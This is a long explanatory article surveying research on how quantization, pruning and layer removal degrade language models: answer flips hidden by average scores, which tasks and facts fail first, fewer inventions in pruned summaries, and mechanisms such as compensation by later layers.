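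People chose which of these comparisons to publish, so they don't show how compression behaves on average. Most involve 2023 models quantized by volunteers. Newer releases from a single vendor flipped 4.8% of answers, compared with 13.7% for the older group, but the score still understated the flips by about the same factor. Some flips have nothing to do with compression, such as those Yamamoto and Matsuura saw when only the batching of requests changed.

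Flips can make the choice between two compression methods almost arbitrary. Singh made two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with GPTQ and one with AWQ, and gave them the same 1,000 mathematics problems. The GPTQ copy scored 74.3% and the AWQ copy 73.7%, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ copy and 8.5% only by the AWQ copy. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different sample of calibration text changed which method scored higher. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a threshold, set in advance, for what counted as a negligible difference.

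Averages can also hide a large loss on a single task. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1% to 4%. But a 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% at recognizing toxic comments, and an 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% at judging whether film reviews were positive.

Multiple-choice tests can't reveal garbled text, but Dutta and colleagues also looked at longer answers. They had GPT-4 grade the models' responses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Models with many flips scored clearly lower, and the text grew steadily worse in ways noticeable only on close reading.

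### The order in which abilities fail

Wang and Bagci, radiology researchers at Northwestern University, tested whether these losses follow a pattern. They took eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and damaged each in up to seven ways. Three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. The other four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. They increased the damage in steps, in most cases from a level that left about 95% of the model's ability to one that left about 8%. This gave more than 1,100 combinations of model, type of damage and level of damage.

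The researchers tested each damaged model on 16 tasks of 300 questions each. Some tasks were simple, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming a country's capital, copying a nonsense word or looking up a code listed in the prompt. Others came from standard tests of science, reading and common sense. Every question appeared in four formats. In the choice format, the model wrote nothing, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the listed answers. In the other three, the model had to write the answer alone, inside a line of JSON (a format programs use to exchange data), or twice with a comma in between.

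Wang and Bagci preregistered most of the study. They wrote down their predictions and success criteria, and locked the analysis scripts, before taking the measurements for each test. They label the remaining analyses exploratory.

Comparing tasks requires a correction for guessing, which earns half marks on a yes-no test and nothing on a question without options. Wang and Bagci measured how much of the model's lead over guessing survived:

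c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

Correcting for guessing can change the results considerably. Huang and colleagues' first-token faults cut accuracy on BoolQ by 4.2 points, from 83.7% to 79.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so c is 29.5/33.7, or 0.88, and the faults removed about 12% of the models' accuracy above chance. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. Nine shrank, vanished or reversed after this correction or when tasks were compared within one format. One that reversed was Sun and colleagues' finding that hardware faults harm written answers more than multiple-choice ones.

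Wang and Bagci found that the kind of damage determined how fast a model declined but had little influence on which abilities failed first. They gave each task a fragility score and measured how well the scores correlated across kinds of damage, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores under two kinds of random damage to the same model had a median correlation of 0.90. Scores under the three compression methods correlated with those under random damage at 0.875, even though compression is carefully targeted. Felicio's comparison with noise also suggests that careful selection reduces the amount of damage but may not change its character much.

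The answer margin in the intact model was the best predictor of a task's fragility. Tasks with small margins failed early, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the differences between tasks. Accuracy before the damage was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so difficulty alone doesn't explain which tasks fail first. Naming capitals was among the most robust tasks in every model, while arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add.

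Answer format mattered about as much as the task. Under random damage, performance declined about 1.5 times as fast when the model had to write the bare answer as when it only had to choose one, 2.5 times as fast when it had to answer in JSON, and 8 times as fast when it had to write the answer twice. Much of the faster decline in the write-it-twice format came from failures to follow the template, not lost knowledge. At intermediate doses of damage, 83% of the errors in that format broke the template, and 79% of those replies still contained the right answer.

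For bare answers, only 0.2% of errors broke the required form. Wang and Bagci conclude that a damaged model's errors are fluent, but this figure supports that only weakly, because a bare answer has almost no form to break. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, and the scoring program read only the first non-empty line of a bare answer, so the experiment was unlikely to catch endless repetition or text that starts well and then becomes incoherent.

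### Where the predictions failed

Several of the preregistered tests failed. Within each model, the order of loss under GPTQ matched the order under random damage, but the GPTQ order differed between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095 for GPTQ, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. The GPTQ figure comes from only six pairs of models, but it still matters because quantization is so common and because it means one model's losses under GPTQ are a poor guide to another's.

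The order also did not hold for longer tasks. Wang and Bagci gave four models mathematics problems to solve step by step, programs to write, detailed instructions to follow and software functions to call. They predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same place in the ranking under noise and under Wanda, but only ten (62.5%) did. Step-by-step mathematics became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. Wang and Bagci therefore limit their claims to short answers, which leaves out much of what people now use language models for.

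In a third test, Wang and Bagci tried to predict the size of the losses. They measured a compressed model on four tasks and used the model's fragility under random damage to predict its accuracy on the other twelve. The predictions were typically off by 11 to 12 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that every ability declines equally, but short of their target of 10 or less. Two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by almost 12 points, so much better predictions may not have been possible.

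Finally, they repeated the main analyses with chance set to zero for all written answers. The shared order remained, but only five of the eight models were more robust at choosing an answer than at writing it, fewer than the seven they had required.

### Do rare facts go first?

Damage also removes some facts within a task before others. Wang and Bagci suspected that rare facts would be the most fragile. The developers have not disclosed the models' training data, so Wang and Bagci estimated how rare each fact was by searching Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For capitals, they counted how often the country and the capital appear together. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they counted how often the answer appears.

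Among the facts that the intact model knew, the more frequent ones survived more damage. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ. It was only 0.08 for codes that the model could look up in the prompt, as expected if the effect comes from stored knowledge. The pattern appeared under all seven kinds of damage, but it is only a tendency, since a correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how much damage a fact survives. Wang and Bagci cite a precedent from 2019, when Hooker and colleagues found that compressed image classifiers lose accuracy on rare and atypical pictures first.

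The wrong answers seemed to become more familiar ones. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it gave a more frequent name than the right one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Wang and Bagci compare this with semantic dementia, a brain disease in which patients lose less familiar knowledge first and their errors tend towards familiar things.

The percentages for capitals are weaker evidence of this drift than they look, because they cover only the 2% to 11% of wrong answers that named another capital on the researchers' list. Some of the pattern would also appear if the wrong names were chosen at random. If damage mostly removes the rarest quarter of capitals, another capital picked at random would be more frequent than the lost one almost nine times in ten.

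The multiple-choice analysis avoids that problem because it compares the wrong options only with each other. With three wrong options, chance would put a third of the errors on the most frequent one, but 48% to 62% of the damaged models' errors fell on it. Answers to yes-no questions also shifted towards whichever answer was more common. All of these analyses were exploratory. If the drift is real, it makes errors harder to spot, since a familiar wrong name is more likely to sound right.

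Wu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern for rare facts. They split PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, into three equal groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page receives. For each group, they calculated what share of their original accuracy the models kept after compression. The models remained most accurate on popular subjects in nearly all settings where they still worked. But they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, this happened in 82 of 105.

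Wang and Bagci offer two reasons for the disagreement. One is that Wu and colleagues measured the popularity of a question's subject, not the frequency of its answer. If someone asks which country an obscure village is in, the subject is rare but the answer may be "France". Similarly, few texts may mention the person who wrote the screenplay of a famous film.

Wang and Bagci used capitals to separate the effect of how often a country is mentioned from the effect of how often its capital is mentioned. Among countries mentioned about equally often, more frequently mentioned capitals survived longer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The frequency of the country made no consistent difference among capitals mentioned about equally often.

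The other reason is that Wu and colleagues' retention figures include questions the intact model got wrong. The share of accuracy that a group keeps is

retention = (right before − lost + gained) / right before

Suppose an intact model correctly answers 450 of 1,000 questions about popular subjects and 150 of 1,000 about obscure ones. Compression makes it lose 30% of its right answers in each group and gain 15 in each by luck. Its score on popular subjects falls to (450 − 135 + 15)/450, or 73%, of the original, while its score on obscure subjects falls to (150 − 45 + 15)/150, or 80%. The score on obscure subjects falls by a smaller share because 15 lucky answers are a larger fraction of 150 than of 450.

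Wu and colleagues' appendix allows a partial check, because it also reports losses among only the questions that the intact model got right. On Head-to-Tail, these losses were larger for popular subjects than for obscure ones in 48 of 105 combinations, about what chance would give, so the way of counting may explain much of the pattern there. On PopQA, however, popular subjects still lost more in 93 of 105 combinations, so lucky gains can't fully explain the pattern.

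Two explanations remain for the PopQA result. The obscure subjects may tend to have common answers, or the intact model may have got some questions right by defaulting to a common answer, which could survive compression better than real knowledge. Wang and Bagci did not test either explanation on Wu and colleagues' data, but someone could by sorting the PopQA questions by how common their answers are. Until then, the claim that compression removes rare facts first is well supported for capitals and one set of science questions, but in doubt elsewhere. Whether or not that claim holds, a compressed model is usually least accurate on obscure subjects, because the intact model was already weak on them.

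### Fewer inventions in summaries

Pruning doesn't always increase fluent errors. Chrysostomou and colleagues removed half the weights from five models, using the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, and asked the intact and pruned models to summarize news articles, legal contracts and medical studies. A typical invention would be saying that a boxer was born in Boston when the article says Bolton. They used three automatic measures of how well a summary agrees with its source. In 284 of 300 comparisons, the pruned model had a significantly lower risk of inventing things.

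People then compared 100 pairs of summaries for each of two models, without knowing which summary came from the pruned version.

| Number of pairs (out of 100) in which this summary had more | Intact Llama-2 7B | Pruned Llama-2 7B | Intact Mistral 7B | Pruned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

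The improvement for Llama is substantial, but the difference of two pairs for Mistral could easily be chance. Both pruned models left out more and repeated themselves more than the intact models, and the judges more often thought the intact model's summary matched the article's meaning better.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of the knowledge stored in the weights, which makes the model rely more on the document it is summarizing. They found that heavily pruned models reused more of the document's wording, and that the risk of invented content fell as this overlap rose. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, since pruning might make a model copy more for some other reason. Copying could also inflate a model's scores on the automatic measures. Two of the three check whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, and a copied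 sentence passes easily even if the summary as a whole misses the document's main point.

This result is compatible with the loss of facts elsewhere. A model asked to name a capital relies on its weights, where damage can erase the answer, but a model summarizing an article has the facts in its prompt. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the benefit may differ for current ones. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models in the Biomedical Domain*, a 2026 study of pruned medical models, cites the summarization result and concludes that the effect of pruning depends on the task. The trade may not be a good one for someone who reads only the summary, since missing information is as hard to notice as invented information.

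## What is lost when whole layers are removed?

Engineers remove whole layers because this speeds up a model on any hardware. Qwen2.5-7B generates text about 31% faster with a quarter of its layers removed, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. The damage varies widely by task.

### How engineers choose the layers

Most methods remove the layers that change the running total least. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured how far a block of layers turns the total in a new direction. If x is the list of numbers entering the block and y is the list leaving it, the angular distance is

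d = (1/π) × arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖) )

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. The researchers averaged this distance over sample texts for every possible starting layer, then deleted the block with the smallest average. Another common measure, Block Influence, scores each layer separately as one minus the cosine, which is 0.05 for a cosine of 0.95.

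After the cut, the next layer receives x, the input to the removed layers, instead of y, their output. If the two are similar, it can work almost as before. Gromov and colleagues found that deeper layers usually change the running total passed between layers the least, except for the last layer, which changes it a great deal. But a layer that barely changes the total may still supply the digit that a calculation needs.

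### Exam scores hold while mathematics falls

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, then retrained them briefly on web text to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost level as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% in the Llama-2 models.

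Gromov and colleagues published a curve showing that Llama-2-70B got worse at the GSM8K mathematics problems as soon as it lost any layers. Wang and Bagci put its score at roughly 50.0% with all its layers and 10.6% with a fifth of them removed.

One possible reason is that a written solution has many tokens, so errors have more chances to build up. To test this, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and the scores still held at first. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday scenes continue, fell immediately even though the model writes nothing for that test. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because writing out the reasoning cut the intact model's score from about 69% to 43%. The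 score therefore had much less room to fall, and the model's answers may not have depended on what it wrote.

### What goes wrong in the text

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with one layer removed at a time and no retraining. The tests covered mathematics problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval+) and summaries of news articles (XSUM). Removing some layers, such as several early ones in Qwen, made little difference. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, and the depth of these layers varied by model. Summarization mostly held up unless the model's text had become generally degenerate.

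Larger cuts also lowered math and programming scores more than summary scores, even after the researchers retrained the models on answers written by the intact versions. With two of its 28 layers removed, chosen by Block Influence, Qwen kept 88% of its GSM8K math score, 69% of its programming score and 91% of its summary score. With seven removed, it kept 33%, 28% and 86%.

Summarization doesn't always survive the removal of layers, however. When the researchers removed two layers from the end of Llama, it kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summarization score. The paper doesn't explain the drop in summarization, but Llama may have kept writing after finishing each summary, as Mistral did after other answers when it lost layer 24.

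The failures differ in how easily a reader could notice them:

| Failure | Example | Visible without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same phrases keep returning | Yes |
| Rambling | The model gives a valid answer and keeps writing | Yes, though the answer may be right |
| Arithmetic slip | 32 × 6 = 364 | Only to someone who checks the sum |
| Mismatched brackets | `arr[n - 1 - i)` | To a careful programmer, and to any computer that tries to run it |
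| Undefined variable | The program uses a name it never set | To a careful programmer, or when that line runs |
| Valid program, wrong result | The program runs but fails its tests | Usually not |

The arithmetic slip comes from a problem about a man whose 32 chickens each lay six eggs a day. The model set up the problem correctly, and its solution looks competent except for the numbers. It wrote 364 eggs a day instead of 192, then incorrectly multiplied 364 by seven to get 2,448. The correct weekly total is 1,344.

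Repetition couldn't explain all the losses, because text quality stayed largely intact near some of the steepest drops in performance in Qwen and Llama. The researchers therefore tested arithmetic separately, using problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. The intact Qwen gave the right digit the highest probability 96% of the time. This fell to 37% with seven layers removed, and retraining raised it only to 74%.

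Qwen also had to supply the missing bracket in 200 Python expressions that each lacked one closing bracket. Accuracy fell from 85% to 40%, and retraining brought it back to only 49.5%. There are three kinds of closing bracket, so if the test used them equally often, a model that always predicted a closing bracket but picked the kind at random could score about 33%.

To see how much these slips matter in full solutions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the retrained seven-layer cut. Errors of arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23, while errors of logic barely changed, from 67 to 66. The paper emphasizes the arithmetic, but these are shares of the wrong answers, and the damaged model gave far more wrong answers. Multiplying the shares by each model's error rate gives a different picture:

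| Errors per 1,000 problems | Intact Qwen | Seven layers removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 71 | 466 |
| Arithmetic only | 15 | 162 |
| Both | 1 | 35 |
| Answer not extracted, or bad format | 19 | 42 |

Faulty logic accounts for about two-thirds of the additional errors. Such errors are harder to spot than a wrong sum, because the reader has to know how to solve the problem to notice them. Only 6% of the damaged model's errors involved format or extraction, which suggests that most were fluent. However, the classification had no category for repetition, so looping answers could have been counted under other categories.

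More retraining helped only partly. The researchers retrained all the weights of the cut models on solutions to GSM8K's own practice problems. Qwen's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before the cut, and Llama's rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before the cut, but more than half of the solutions it was retrained on were wrong, so the cut may not be the only reason for its low score.

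### Why accuracy drops suddenly

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tried to explain the abrupt fall on multiple-choice tests. They read off a provisional answer after every layer by applying the model's final rescaling step and output matrix to the running total, as if the network ended there. They then calculated a decision margin for each layer l:

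DM(l) = average over questions of (logit of the right option − highest logit of a wrong option)

This is the answer margin measured partway through the network. It was negative in the early layers and turned positive quite suddenly, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this point the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase.

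In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the same option ranked highest for almost every question. Over the next five layers the choices became more varied, and then the right answers emerged.

When Shi and colleagues removed layers from the Decisive Phase, the margin shrank but usually stayed positive. This barely affects accuracy, because an answer with a margin of 0.5 counts as much as one with a margin of 4. Accuracy collapses when about the same amount of removal pushes the margin below zero on many questions. This would also fit a puzzling result from Gromov and colleagues, whose retrained models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, with no sudden change at the point where their exam scores collapsed.

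Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that collapse comes from cutting into the Silent Phase, which leaves too few layers for the transition to happen. In the longest removal sequence for Llama3-8B, the first eleven layers removed all came from layer 18 or later. The twelfth was layer 17, and with all twelve missing, the model had collapsed. Retraining partly restored the transition after twelve removals but not after thirteen. Across models and tasks, a later transition was associated with an earlier collapse, with a correlation of −0.96, but this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests because it comes from only three models.

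Some of their other results fit the claim less well. The first four layers they removed from Qwen3-4B included layer 2, near the start of the Silent Phase, but the model did not collapse. Llama3-8B scored 72% on the ARC-Challenge science questions without layer 17 and 83% without layer 19, but it scored 81% on BoolQ in both cases. The method is also limited because the output matrix was trained to decode the final total, so a negative margin at an early layer may mean that the matrix can't yet decode an answer the network has already computed.

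A collapsed model keeps choosing the same option whatever the question. A reader would notice this from a page of its answers, but not from a single "B".

### Is writing an answer more fragile than recognizing it?

These results seem to show that damaged models can still recognize answers they can no longer produce. Part of that difference comes from guessing, which the chance-corrected score of Wang and Bagci removes by counting only accuracy above chance. The raw scores in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* show how much the correction matters. These are for Qwen with seven layers removed, after retraining:

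| Test | Chance | Intact | Damaged | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 74.1% | 40.4% | 55% | 31% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25% | 62.6% | 43.4% | 69% | 49% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 79.1% | 77.7% | 98% | 95% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0% | 89.4% | 29.4% | 33% | 33% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 0% | 73.2% | 20.7% | 28% | 28% |

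The model seems to keep much more of its ability on MMLU than on GSM8K before the correction, but slightly less afterwards. Over all seven multiple-choice tests in the paper, the correction lowers the average share kept from 81% to 64%. The average for the four written tasks is 47%, so the gap halves from 34 percentage points to 17. Wang and Bagci report a similar reduction across the paper's models.

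Removing layers can also badly damage a model's ability to recognize correct answers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) tests six ways of removing seven of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B and repairing the model. Its average score on five multiple-choice tests fell from 60.0% to between 44.2% and 47.1%. Guessing would average 35%, so the model kept only 37% to 48% of its original margin above guessing.

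The remaining gap could come from the tasks themselves, since mathematics and everyday physics differ in more than the form of the answer. The arithmetic experiment provides a fairer test for layer removal because it also let Qwen write its answers to the same questions freely. Accuracy on the freely written answers fell from 80% to 22%, so the model kept 28% of its score. In the single-digit version, it kept 31% after a correction for one-in-ten guessing. The two figures are almost equal, but the 28% assumes that none of the written answers were lucky guesses. If the damaged model was also guessing digits when it wrote, the same correction lowers the 28% to 17%.

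Wang and Bagci's finding that writing an answer is more fragile than choosing one has the same problem. The finding weakened when they set the chance level to zero for every written answer. Broken templates don't explain the finding, because writing was still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing when they gave credit for the right answer in any form.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found a larger gap between recall and recognition after removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, which leaves all the layers in place. They asked 200 questions in each of nine languages. Relative to the accuracy each format had to lose, accuracy fell by 0.21 when the model answered unaided, 0.10 when it saw four candidate answers and wrote one, and 0.05 when the researchers only compared the candidates' probabilities. Smaller Qwen models did not show this advantage for recognition.

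Their experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Each prompt included a passage containing the answer, and the wrong options came from other questions, so the model could often pick the right option just by matching it to the passage. The researchers also scored written answers strictly. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which they counted as wrong.

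Many of the lost answers were still recoverable. When the pruned model could choose the right answer but no longer write it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates. The share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, while accuracy when the model always picked its most likely token fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

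## Why can a damaged network still write well-formed text?

A model with missing layers can set out a word problem neatly and still get 364 for 32 × 6. Nobody trained it to stay neat after losing layers, so the neatness needs an explanation. Researchers have suggested several, which could all be true at once. They have tested some on damaged language models and only inferred others from intact models or much smaller networks.

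### Secure answers survive

Damage disturbs the score of every token, but an answer changes only where the disturbance exceeds the answer margin. Wang and Bagci fitted a formula for c, the share of its ability that a task keeps after correction for guessing:

c = exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task, which is the same at every dose. The formula explained 87% to 95% of the variation in losses under random noise, zeroed weights and silenced neurons. It explained 74% to 88% under layer removal and 70% to 93% under the compression methods.

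Wang and Bagci then derived a link between fragility and margin. Suppose a question has margin m, and damage shifts that margin by a random amount of typical size σ. Whether the answer survives depends only on the ratio m/σ, since doubling both numbers changes nothing. But the formula multiplies a number that belongs to the task by a number that belongs to the damage. Both statements can hold at every dose only if the two numbers are powers:

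n ∝ m^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β

If h grows with the variance of the disturbance, σ², then β is 2. The median β fitted to the eight models was 1.95.

With β at 2, a task with half the margin of another is four times as fragile. When the secure task keeps 80% of its ability, the fragile one keeps 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The fragile task keeps 81% under lighter damage that leaves the secure task with 95%, but only 6% under heavier damage that leaves the secure task with 50%. These figures are only typical, because β ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across the models. The 41% would become 69% at the lowest β and 15% at the highest.

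The margin law is a useful summary of how whole tasks fail, but Wang and Bagci fitted it to data they had already seen. The power law also follows only if the exponential formula is exact, and ordinary bell-shaped noise would not produce exactly that formula. The law works less well for single questions, although its derivation starts from one. On the science questions, a question's margin predicted its survival fairly well when the model only had to choose an answer (correlations of 0.55 to 0.66), but poorly when it had to write one (0.04 to 0.27).

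### Does grammar have larger margins than facts?

If grammar has larger margins than facts, the same disturbance could change the facts and leave the grammar intact. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a logit of 10, "Sydney" 8 and the best ungrammatical token 2. "Canberra" has a margin of 2 over "Sydney" but 8 over the ungrammatical token. If damage lowers the logit for "Canberra" by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, "Sydney" becomes the top choice, still 6 ahead of the ungrammatical token. Whenever the strongest wrong candidate is grammatical, the margin for the fact is smaller than the margin for the grammar.

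This is an inference, because Wang and Bagci measured the margins between candidate answers, not between well-formed and malformed text. A larger margin also gives only limited protection. The vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that would be nonsense at a given position, and a strong enough disturbance could give any of them the highest score.

Damaged models provide a little indirect support. Sun and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to write summaries tolerated memory faults better than the general version. They suggest that the extra training may have strengthened its ability to write structured, fluent sentences, but did not test that explanation.

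Damage can also break the form of an answer while leaving its content correct. Wang and Bagci's models often broke the write-it-twice template but still gave the right answer. Similarly, when damaged models had to call software functions in a strict format, 68% of the errors that damage caused were format failures, and 77% of those failures still named the right function with the right arguments. Some facts are also very secure. For example, the capitals of well-known countries had one of the four largest margins in every model.

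Wang and Bagci tried to explain the fragility of templates by measuring margins at each format's individual tokens. By that measure, JSON should have failed first, because its template has the most tokens to get right, but the write-it-twice format failed first. Everyday grammar may have larger margins than either format, because it appears in almost every sentence of a model's training text, while a template that appears in one prompt is far less familiar, but no one has measured them.

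### Other parts of the network compensate

A network can also lose a part and still do what that part helped it do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring layers in small, older models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that their exact order matters little. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions.

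Lad and colleagues suspect that the running total explains this robustness. Because each layer adds to the total, information can reach the output by many short routes, so losing one should matter little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that deleting any single layer except the first had almost no effect on perplexity. It cites a similar result from 2016, that image networks tolerated lost layers only if they had a running total.

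McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether a language model with 7 billion weights compensates for disruption to one of its layers. They used prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured how strongly each later layer supported the original answer, "baseball".

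After a layer was replaced, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer had added 2 to the logit of "baseball", replacing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

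The effect is less consistent on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads in several families of models. Later parts of the model often compensated for the loss, but only partly, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, they overcompensated.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the rescaling step at the top of the network. Disabling a head tends to shrink the running total, so the rescaling step divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever remains. If S is the divisor before the damage and S′ the divisor after it, z is the original logit of the right token, and D is the change in the head's own contribution, then

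change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × z + (S/S′) × D

Suppose z is 10, D is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% increase in scale recovers almost two-fifths of the loss. But rescaling multiplies the logits of wrong tokens by the same factor, so it can't restore the right answer to first place once a wrong token has overtaken it.

### Is it really repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for damage were already at work in the intact model, although the term "self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

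The researchers varied the signal from these neurons, with a strength s of 1 for normal, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. For most components, the contribution E followed a straight line:

E = a + g × s

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope g reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights, because they counteract the main signal in the intact model and their effect shrinks in proportion as that signal weakens. Suppose the main neuron adds 4 to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 3. If the neuron fails, the counterweight's subtraction disappears too, so the total falls by 3 instead of 4. The smaller loss looks like repair, although no component has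 switched on to compensate.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that dormant backups matter only after the main components are gone. The two results may be compatible. If a is 1 and g is −1, a component contributes nothing when the signal is normal and 1 when it is absent, so it looks dormant even though it follows the same straight line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of line in seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, on a task that *Conditional Co-Ablation* also uses.

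Parts of an undamaged model often work against each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. The correction also grew or shrank with the previous layer's output, so losing a layer would presumably leave the next one with less to reverse. GPT-2 does not show this pattern but still compensates for damage, so the pattern can't fully explain how models compensate.

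Compensation is the best-supported of these mechanisms because researchers have tested it directly on damaged language models. However, most of the experiments disabled one small part and left the parts that compensate for it intact, whereas pruning and quantization can alter every layer. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation on factual answers, so it protects facts as well as grammar. It therefore helps explain why light damage does little harm, but does not explain why grammar should outlast facts.

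### Settling into a learned state

An older explanation comes from models of reading disorders. In *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, which Wang and Bagci cite, Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged a small network that had learned to read words, and it then produced real words that were wrong.

In an attractor network, the units send signals back to one another, and the network's state changes step by step until it settles into a stable state, called an attractor. Training makes the states that represent known words into attractors, so nearby states move towards them.

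A network with a single number, x, can illustrate the process. At each step, x becomes tanh(2x), where tanh is a function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. If x starts at 0.3, it moves to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92, and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it moves to −0.20, −0.38 and −0.64, and settles at −0.96. Suppose 0.96 stands for "cat" and −0.96 for "cot". If damage shifts the starting point from 0.3 to −0.1, the network settles on "cot" instead of "cat". Both are valid words, so the final state doesn't show that the starting point was shifted.

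Transformers don't settle in this way. For each token, the signal passes through every layer once, and each layer has its own weights. The closest equivalent is choosing a token. However disturbed the scores are, the program picks an entry from the vocabulary, and the next step starts from that token's standard embedding. This discards some of the disturbance, although the key-value cache preserves some of it. But choosing from the vocabulary doesn't guarantee well-formed text, because gibberish can consist entirely of valid tokens. The attractor is therefore an analogy for language models, not a tested mechanism.

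The comparison with semantic dementia also comes from this research on small networks. Patients with the disease lose less familiar knowledge first, drift towards familiar answers, and lose the ability to name things before the ability to recognize them. According to Wang and Bagci, networks of 100 to 300 units reproduced these patterns wherever researchers damaged them.

Wang and Bagci see the same patterns in their much larger language models, most clearly in the early loss of rare answers. They claim a resemblance only in what is lost and in what order, not in the mechanism. A system that has had more practice with common things might retain them better whether or not it has attractors.

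### The pull towards probable text

Language models learn to predict likely text, which can distort even an undamaged model's answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The rules were just as clear when the answer was improbable, so its probability should not have mattered.

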